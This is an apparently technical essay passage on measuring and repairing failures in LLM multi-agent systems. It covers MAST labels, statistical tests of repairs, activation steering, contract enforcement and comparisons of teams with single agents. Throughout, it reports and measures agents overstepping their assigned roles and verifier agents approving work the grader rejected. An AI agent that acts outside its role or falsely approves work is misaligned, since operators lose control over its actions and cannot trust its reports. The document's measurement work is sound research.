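A rate can show how common a failure is, but not whether it matters. One way to investigate that is to compare successful and failed runs. Cemri and colleagues did this for ChatDev and MetaGPT without telling the judge how each run had ended. Their percentages are consistent with 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs for MetaGPT.

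The judge flagged no role violations or ignored input in these 60 runs, but this doesn't show that the two failures are harmless, or even very rare. The result is compatible with the judge flagging up to about 5% of runs in the long term.

The same small numbers weaken Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that information withholding and unawareness of termination conditions are likely to derail a task. They base it on these failures appearing almost only in failed runs, but withholding occurred in just one failed run per system. If those two labels had been assigned to runs at random, both would have gone to failed runs 40% of the time. For termination, with two cases per system, the figure is about 15%. The total number of labels doesn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones well either, at about 1.3 per failed run and just over 1 per successful run.

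A larger difference appears in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study of single agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. The study applied MAST labels to runs from three models on ITBench, a benchmark of IT problems.

| Failure and model | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification, Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
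| Incorrect verification, Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| Incorrect verification, GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |
| Step repetition, Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 71% |

Repeating a step is evidently normal for these agents, but approving a wrong result is associated with failure. Some of that association comes from the label itself, because an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and still submits it has almost by definition verified incorrectly.

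The 66% is the share of failed runs that have the label, which is easy to confuse with the share of labelled runs that fail. The second share depends on how often the agent fails overall. With Gemini's percentages, 61% of labelled runs would be failures if a quarter of all runs failed, and 93% if three quarters did. Publishing the four counts (failed and successful runs, with and without the label) lets readers calculate either share.

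### A repeated figure and a changed one

Jha and colleagues also list 14 percentages, including 1.5% for role violation and 1.9% for ignored input, which they describe as prevalence rates across their own trajectories. All 14 match MAST's figures, which is very unlikely to happen with different agents on different tasks, so the list is probably not independent confirmation of MAST. Jha and colleagues' agents also worked alone, so they had no other agent's input to ignore.

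The list was almost certainly copied from MAST, so counting it as a second measurement would be a mistake. Jha and colleagues say their design eliminates two groups of failures that make up more than two thirds of those observed, but that proportion describes the systems in the MAST collection. Their counts for each model do appear to be their own. For example, the judge marked step repetition 86 times for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 times for Gemini 3 Flash.

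MAST's percentages have changed between versions. An earlier version, based on a little over 200 traces, gave 0.5% for role violation and 0.17% for ignored input. The smallest total that fits all 14 of its percentages is 601 labels, or about three per trace. With that total, three labels would be for role violation and one for ignored input.

The later figures are three and eleven times as high, but they are weak evidence that agents got worse, because the collection grew to 1,642 traces and its mix of systems, models and tasks changed. The mix can matter a lot. In the 400 open-model runs, the judge found 96 cases of ignored input, 82 of them with CodeLlama. Anyone who quotes a MAST percentage should say which version it comes from.

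### What bug reports count

Role problems account for 36 (3.8%) of the 944 bug reports in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. This percentage measures something different from the MAST and ChatDev figures, although it falls between them. Thirty of the reports concern software that failed to assign roles properly, and the other six concern wrong role labels in a log or chat history. In one of the six, the software recorded a user agent's messages as the assistant's, but the agents may have kept to their roles.

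Some reports that resemble role violations or ignored input appear under other headings. The researchers classed an agent's use of tools registered for another agent as a tool problem. When agents kept using example.com instead of the address they had been given, the researchers classed that as an orchestration problem. They recorded only the first problem in each report, so a role violation mentioned second would not be counted.

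The mix of projects affects the percentages too. Google's agent development kit supplied 142 of the 944 reports, and ChatDev supplied only six. People also report what they notice, so a crash will prompt a complaint but a reviewer agent that quietly repairs the coder's program rarely will. Bug reports are useful for finding faults in a framework, such as lost messages, but they can't show how often agents overstep their roles.

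### Multi-agent systems against a single agent

A lone agent can't take over a colleague's job or ignore a colleague's message, so its rates for both failures are zero by definition. Comparing it with a team requires a type of failure that either can have.

Shen and colleagues measured how often agents went off track on 45 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. They tested a single agent and six kinds of multi-agent system, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each step contributed to the original goal. The multi-agent systems went off track two to five times as often as the single agent, and nearly all the off-track steps repeated something an agent had already tried.

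This fits the complaint that agents in teams start over instead of building on earlier work, but the judge's definition of off-task work includes "repeating covered ground", so it may count a reviewer that reruns the coder's test, even if its role requires that. The ratio also doesn't show how common off-task work is, since a fivefold difference could mean 5% of steps compared with 1%, or 50% compared with 10%.

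Setups with more off-track steps didn't always solve fewer tasks. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the single agent solved 57.3%, agents arranged in a chain solved 58.4%, and a MetaGPT-style team solved 46.1%. A team can apparently waste steps and still finish the task, although it does more work.

Shen and colleagues also measured something closer to role violation, the share of steps that strayed from the agent's assigned subgoal. It was 14.9% for a lead agent with subagents and 37.7% for the MetaGPT-style team. These figures may not hold for ordinary tasks, because they come from only seven tasks, the ones the researchers' own system had chosen to divide among agents. They also don't measure role violation exactly, since a step can stray from its subgoal without doing another agent's job.

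They also found that between 4% and 30% of the messages agents sent one another were irrelevant to the receiver, depending on the system. An agent that ignores such a message has done nothing wrong, so a count of ignored messages should exclude the irrelevant ones first. Otherwise, the agents in the system with the most irrelevant messages will look the least attentive.

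## Repairing the failures and measuring again

A new prompt takes little effort to try, while training a model requires labelled examples and hardware. It makes sense to try the simplest repairs first, because in several tests they gave much of the benefit. However, any repair can cause new failures, and some published gains were measured on so few tasks that chance could explain them.

### New prompts and a review loop

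Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev. One was the revised role prompts, meant to let only a superior close a discussion. The other changed the workflow so that ChatDev, which normally goes through its phases once, repeats the work until the chief technology officer confirms that the program satisfies every review, or until the rounds run out. They tested both repairs on 32 small programs and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems.

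| Version | Successful programs, out of 32 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 (25.0%) | 89.6% |
| Revised role prompts | 11 (34.4%) | 90.3% |
| Review loop | 13 (40.6%) | 91.5% |

To see whether chance could explain these gains, compare the versions task by task. Tasks that succeed in both versions or fail in both say nothing about the repair. Let $f$ be the number of tasks it fixed and $b$ the number it broke. If the repair made no difference, each changed task was equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is

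$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(f,b)} \binom{f+b}{i}\Big/\,2^{\,f+b}.$$

This is the exact McNemar test. Cemri and colleagues don't list which tasks changed, but at best the review loop fixed five tasks and broke none, which gives $p = 2/2^5 \approx 0.06$, and the revised prompts fixed three and broke none, which gives $p = 0.25$. Any broken task would make these values higher. For example, if the review loop fixed seven tasks and broke two, $p$ is 0.18. So neither gain is significant at the usual 5% level, however the tasks changed. The repairs may well have worked, but 32 tasks are too few to tell. On HumanEval, the review loop solved only about three more problems than the original.

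The loop also gives ChatDev more attempts at each program. Cemri and colleagues didn't give the original version the same number, so the extra attempts may explain the gain just as well as the officer's approval does.

The results for MathChat were mixed. Cemri and colleagues ran each version six times on the same 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a harder variant of a school arithmetic benchmark.

| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
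|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Clearer prompt with a verification section | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three agents (solver, coder and verifier) | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the clearer prompt helped significantly, but the small gain from three agents was not significant ($p = 0.4$ on a Wilcoxon test). With GPT-4o, both changes gave $p = 0.03$, the lowest value possible on a paired Wilcoxon test with six repetitions, so the new versions presumably scored higher in all six. The repetitions show that the gain isn't due to the model's random sampling, but they don't show that it would hold on other problems, because they all used the same 200.

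Part of the gain may also be due to format, because the new prompt gives unsolvable problems a boxed answer, which the original lacked.

The MAST judge found fewer failures after the repairs, and in both systems the workflow changes reduced them more than the prompt changes. But on MathChat, the version with three agents never solved more problems than the version with the clearer prompt, and with GPT-4 it solved clearly fewer. A team that looked only at the failure counts would have picked the three-agent version.

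### Keeping agents in their roles

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared four repairs for overstepping on SRDD:

- **Examples.** The role prompt gets one example of proper behaviour and one of overstepping, both from other tasks.
- **Checking and regenerating.** GPT-4o reads each response. If it finds overstepping, the agent gets its old response back with a short explanation and writes a new one.
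- **Fine-tuning.** For each role, a small set of added weights learns from 800 trajectories without overstepping. The model's original weights stay fixed.
- **Activation steering.** Software changes the model's internal values while it writes, more strongly when the probe described earlier estimates a high probability of overstepping.

Steering needs a direction in which to push. Yang and colleagues ran the model on the same inputs with and without the role prompt, and averaged the difference between the activations to get a vector $v$. At every token, the software then replaces the activation $h$ with

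$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,D(h)\,v,$$

where $D(h)$ is the probe's estimate and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. In effect, this repeats the role prompt inside the model whenever the agent starts to stray.

These are the results for ChatDev with Qwen2.5 7B:

| Repair | Tasks with overstepping | Quality score | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67% | 0.755 | 341 s | 37,700 |
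| Examples | 25.92% | 0.813 | 294 s | 31,900 |
| Checking and regenerating | 15.25% | 0.811 | 461 s | 51,300 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 0.830 | 228 s | 26,100 |
| Steering | 7.75% | 0.838 | 211 s | 24,300 |

Steering did best, but the two examples in the prompt achieved 69% of steering's quality gain in one combination of system and model, and between 37% and 52% in the other three. Using examples doesn't require access to the model's weights, so they are worth trying first.

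Checking and regenerating took 35% longer than doing nothing, because the agent had to write a new response whenever the judge rejected one. The scoring also favoured this method, since Yang and colleagues used the same judge and criteria to trigger the rewrites and to count the remaining violations. Even so, 15.25% of tasks contained overstepping.

Fine-tuning did less well elsewhere. In MetaGPT with Llama 3.1 8B, it left overstepping in 19.33% of tasks, slightly more than the examples did (18.75%), while steering left 7.83%. Fine-tuning also needed nearly nine times as much computation per role as preparing the steering. Which agent to train first isn't obvious. When Zhou and colleagues trained only ChatDev's product officer, overstepping with Qwen fell from 46.4% to 18.0%, but training only the chief executive lowered it to just 40.6%. With Llama, training the chief executive alone reduced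 it from 43.4% to less than 1%.

Steering can lower output quality, which the overstepping rate does not measure. Pushing equally hard at every token reduced overstepping further, but the quality score was 0.821 instead of 0.838, and agents that had behaved properly sometimes produced meaningless text. Setting $\alpha$ too high also made the results worse.

All these figures cover only the roles that often overstepped, the only ones Yang and colleagues repaired. If a steered reviewer stopped rewriting programs and the tester started instead, the count would not show the shift. This is a realistic worry because when *TeamBench* blocked agents from using one another's tools, verifiers edited less code but executors did more of the planning.

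A team that can't access the model's weights can enforce a contract on the messages instead. The controller that Maliha and colleagues published in November 2026 scores each message for role drift and works out the nearest version that would fit the role. It then has a model rewrite the message to match, and scores the result before it joins the shared conversation. They tested it with twelve agents built on at least five families of models.

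| Method | Office tasks completed | Software issues resolved | Turns consistent with the role (office tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 59.2% | 30.7% | 67.4% |
| Fixed order of communication | 66.8% | 36.4% | 78.2% |
| Contract enforcement | 76.4% | 44.2% | 93.5% |

Enforcement had a larger advantage over role prompts alone when the researchers deliberately confused the roles. For example, when they routed a correct result through an agent with no authority to act on it, the success rate was 68.4% with enforcement and 39.8% with role prompts only.

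The fall in drift energy from 0.41 to 0.11 is weak evidence because the controller works to reduce that number. The task scores don't have this problem, but it is unclear what produced them. With rewriting switched off, the system still completed 69.7% of the office tasks, 10.5 percentage points more than with role prompts alone. If that version of the controller only detected drift, it's hard to see why the agents did so much better.

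The reported overhead is also surprisingly low. Enforcement raised the average number of model calls per task from 12.4 to 15.2 and the time from 24.3 to 32.4 seconds. But the procedure Maliha and colleagues describe rewrites every message, which should roughly double the calls if each rewrite takes one. Either the controller rewrote only some messages or the count leaves out some of its work, so a team should measure the overhead on its own system before adopting the method.

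### Whether fewer violations mean better work

The fine-tuning by Zhou and colleagues removed most of Qwen's overstepping but raised the quality score only from 0.677 to 0.691. In their summary, they call this score the task success rate and report it alongside a fall in overstepping from 46.4% to 8.4%, which they measured on a different benchmark. On the benchmark used for the quality score, the share of programs that ran fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.6%.

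Yang and colleagues report that steering raised quality by 10% to 11%, or 7 to 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For each repair, the next table compares the drop in overstepping with the gain in quality, both in points and measured on SRDD.

| Study | System, model and repair | Overstepping removed | Quality gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | ChatDev, Qwen, fine-tuning with clarity | 65.8 | 1.4 |
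| | ChatDev, Llama, fine-tuning with clarity | 62.3 | 5.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | ChatDev, Qwen, examples | 16.8 | 5.7 |
| | ChatDev, Qwen, checking and regenerating | 27.4 | 5.6 |
| | ChatDev, Qwen, steering | 34.9 | 8.3 |
| | ChatDev, Qwen, steering at fixed strength | 36.8 | 6.6 |
| | MetaGPT, Llama, steering | 17.5 | 7.6 |

The amount of overstepping a repair removes is a poor guide to how much it improves quality. Some of the mismatch arises because the two groups count overstepping differently, but it also appears within a single study, where checking and regenerating removed more violations than the examples did but improved quality no more. A repair can evidently improve the work in other ways, perhaps because a second draft is better or because an example shows the agent what a good answer looks like. It can also stop harmless violations, such as a product officer closing a discussion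 that was already finished.

The quality score is not very reliable. About half of its gain from steering in ChatDev with Qwen came from a text encoder's measure of how similar the program is to the request. For the unrepaired system with the same model and benchmark, this similarity was 0.69 in one study and 0.36 in the other, so the two groups must have measured it differently. Zhou and colleagues also selected their training conversations using the closing marker that their count of overstepping seems to depend on. Testing whether the finished programs meet their requirements would be a much better way to judge whether keeping agents in their roles helps.

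### Making agents use each other's facts

For input neglect, the most detailed test of a cheap repair is in *The Collaboration Tax*, published in August 2026. Two copies of a model each see half of a puzzle and have to solve it by exchanging messages. The "tax" is the difference between the score of one agent that sees the whole puzzle and the score of the pair. The repair adds four instructions to both agents' prompts:

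- Give the source of every number or position, either your own view or a numbered message from your partner.
- In your second message, ask your partner for one specific fact, and don't act on a guess if the partner can't supply it.
- Before proposing an answer, write down the facts from both views and what follows from them.
- Before the conversation ends, the agent that receives the proposal must show its own recomputation. "I agree" is not enough.

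The study then left out one instruction at a time. The table shows the share of the tax that each version recovered.

| Instructions | All puzzles | Maps and routes | Networks and relations | Schedules and assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 38% | 27% | 41% | 53% |
| Without sources | 28% | 37% | −2% | 46% |
| Without the required question | 18% | 12% | 18% | 28% |
| Without written merging | 36% | 30% | 28% | 55% |
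| Without recomputation | 10% | 2% | 3% | 29% |

Forced recomputation made the biggest difference. The 95% interval is 24% to 52% with all four instructions and −4% to 23% without forced recomputation. The other differences are less certain because their intervals overlap.

Surprisingly, leaving out the instruction to merge facts in writing barely hurt the results, even though whether the agents had merged their facts was the best single predictor of the tax in ordinary transcripts. This may be because an agent that has to recompute the answer must bring both sets of facts together anyway. None of the versions used a single instruction on its own, so the study can't show how well recomputation would work without the others.

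The conversations shortened from 18.2 turns to 15.9, but the messages contained 43% more text in total. The size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain. The main results show an average score increase of 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the analysis of conversation length shows less than half that, from 0.402 to 0.439. The starting score of 0.402 is well below the average of about 0.62 for pairs of all eleven models in the study, so the repair was probably tested mainly on weaker models.

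These instructions are safer than telling an agent to trust its partner, which would make it adopt more wrong messages. Recomputation can catch both ignored facts and false ones. But if the contract tells the coder to build on the plan without repeating steps, a coder that follows the new instructions and recomputes the plan's figures would count as violating its role. The team therefore has to change the contract before labelling the new traces. In the household-expenses system, the contract could require the coder to quote the plan's date format and refund code before writing the program, and leave recomputation to the reviewer, within its limit of two months.

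### Giving the work to one agent

Giving all the input to one agent removes the handoff, so there is no handoff to ignore. *The Collaboration Tax* also gave one agent both halves of each puzzle, in the same partial form the pairs received. Depending on the kind of puzzle, this agent achieved 93% to 97% of the score of an agent given the complete puzzle, while the pairs achieved 57% to 85%. *The Collaboration Tax* therefore attributes at least 80% of the loss to coordination rather than to the difficulty of combining the facts. However, the puzzles were meant to be easy for a single agent, so this test could hardly have favoured a team.

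On harder tasks, a fair comparison between a team of agents and a single agent has to allow for the extra work the team does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies that make this comparison. The multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single agents that had several attempts or a similar budget. In one of the studies, a debate among five agents was more accurate than a single attempt, but less accurate than a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5% and the vote 74.7%.

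*PACE* gives a formula for the number of single-agent attempts that use as many tokens as a debate. With $K$ agents, $T$ rounds and $r$ as the share of tokens in one attempt that the model writes itself, the number is

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r,$$

if each agent reads only its colleagues' latest messages. Three agents debating for two rounds, with answers as long as their prompts ($r = 0.5$), use as many tokens as nine independent attempts. Comparing them with three attempts, or with one, would favour the debate.

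Communication can add information only if the agents know different things. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ what every agent sees, and $X_1, \dots, X_K$ what each agent sees alone. If

$$I(Y;\, X_1, \dots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0,$$

the private material contains nothing further about the answer, and no exchange of messages can supply it. Talking may still help a model to reason, but so may more attempts. Different knowledge isn't enough either, because the agents still have to pass it on and use it. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with an open model, agents with different parts of the evidence debated a four-option question and did worse than random guessing.

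Theoretical arguments support both single-agent and multi-agent designs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents the argument that a single agent is better because summaries passed between agents can lose information but never add any. For multiple agents, it cites a proof that their advantage grows with the number of steps a task requires, and a system that completed a million-step task without error by giving each agent one step. The two sides make different assumptions about context. A single agent avoids handoffs but has to work with an ever longer history, which can cause mistakes.

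The *TeamBench* results are also mixed. On the default scoring, teams passed 35.4% of tasks and single agents with the full requirements passed 15.9%. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed these runs and found that single agents often failed only because they hadn't written the sign-off file, which the verifier normally writes. Counting those runs as passes gives 36.0% for teams and 31.1% for single agents. Most of the teams' apparent advantage therefore came from the single agents' format violation, and the remaining difference could be chance ($p = 0.18$).

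Kim and colleagues found that teams helped most on tasks where a single agent did badly. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the fifth of tasks with the lowest single-agent scores, and 7 to 10 points lower on the three fifths with the highest. Sorting the tasks by those same scores would produce some of this pattern by itself, because a task can land in the lowest group after an unlucky run, and almost any second attempt would then look like an improvement. Sorting the tasks by one set of single-agent runs and comparing the team with a separate set would avoid this.

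For the household-expenses program, merging the planner and the coder is a reasonable first step. The merged agent could read the sample file itself, so no other agent would have to pass on the date format. Merging in the reviewer as well would remove the independent check, which is worth keeping only if it works. When *TeamBench*'s verifiers gave a verdict, they approved 49.4% of the work that the automatic grader rejected. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, Kim and colleagues found that removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. But *Global Coherence* reports a pass rate 11 to 12 points lower without the verifier for six models, although some of that drop may again be due to missing sign-offs. Giving the reviewer programs with planted errors is the quickest way to find out whether it catches them.

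A single agent can't take over another agent's role or ignore its input, so a team that switches to one has to judge the repair by the finished work and its cost.

### Measuring again

1. Before making the repair, write down which failures to count, which version of the contract applies and how large an improvement would justify the cost. Set aside some tasks that nobody looks at while designing the repair.
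2. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks, with the same model and settings. Run the old version again instead of reusing old traces, because the model or an outside service may have changed.
3. Run every task at least three times with each version.
4. If the new version uses more calls, tokens or time, add a comparison in which the old version gets at least as much, for example through extra attempts.
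5. Mix the traces, hide which version produced them, and label them with a detector that played no part in the repair.
6. Compare the versions task by task, and treat repeated runs of one task as a group.
7. Count the other failures too, including those of agents that the repair didn't touch.

Repeated runs matter because outcomes change without any repair. When Kim and colleagues ran the same teams on the same tasks with three random seeds, the outcome changed in 28.9% of cases. At that rate, any two of the runs would disagree on about 19% of tasks, or about six tasks out of 32. The net gains in the ChatDev test were three and five tasks.

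The test also needs enough tasks to detect the repair's effect. Suppose a repair fixes 20% of tasks and breaks 5%, a net gain about as large as the one from ChatDev's review loop. A team would need about 85 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% significance level. Detecting a repair that halves a 15% rate of overstepping, with 10% of tasks fixed and 2.5% newly affected, would take about 170 tasks.

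Using the same detector for the repair and the measurement can make a partial repair look complete. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain overstepping and the judge flags 40 of them. The team regenerates each flagged answer until it passes the judge. If the new answers are all sound, the judge now flags no overstepping, but the 10 cases it missed are still there. Correcting for the judge's known error rate won't reveal them either, because the correction assumes the judge catches 80% of cases, and it catches none of those that remain. The log of the reviewer's file edits and a script that looks for new code in its answers provide independent evidence, and people can label a sample from both the original and repaired versions.

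Suppose the household-expenses team introduces the reviewer's contract and tests it on 120 expense files, running each version three times on each file. The team counts a result for a file if that result occurs in at least two of the three runs. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Files where only the old version had it | Files where only the new version had it | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer oversteps | 18 | 5 | 0.01 |
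| The final program is correct | 9 | 7 | 0.80 |
| The reviewer answers BLOCKED | 0 | 11 | 0.001 |

The contract has almost certainly reduced overstepping. Its effect on the programs is less clear, because the 95% interval for the change in the share of correct programs runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 5. The team should read the 11 newly blocked files next. If the plans contradicted the samples, the reviewer was right to stop, and the planner needs the next repair. If the reviewer stopped at defects it should have described to the coder, the contract has caused a new kind of failure.
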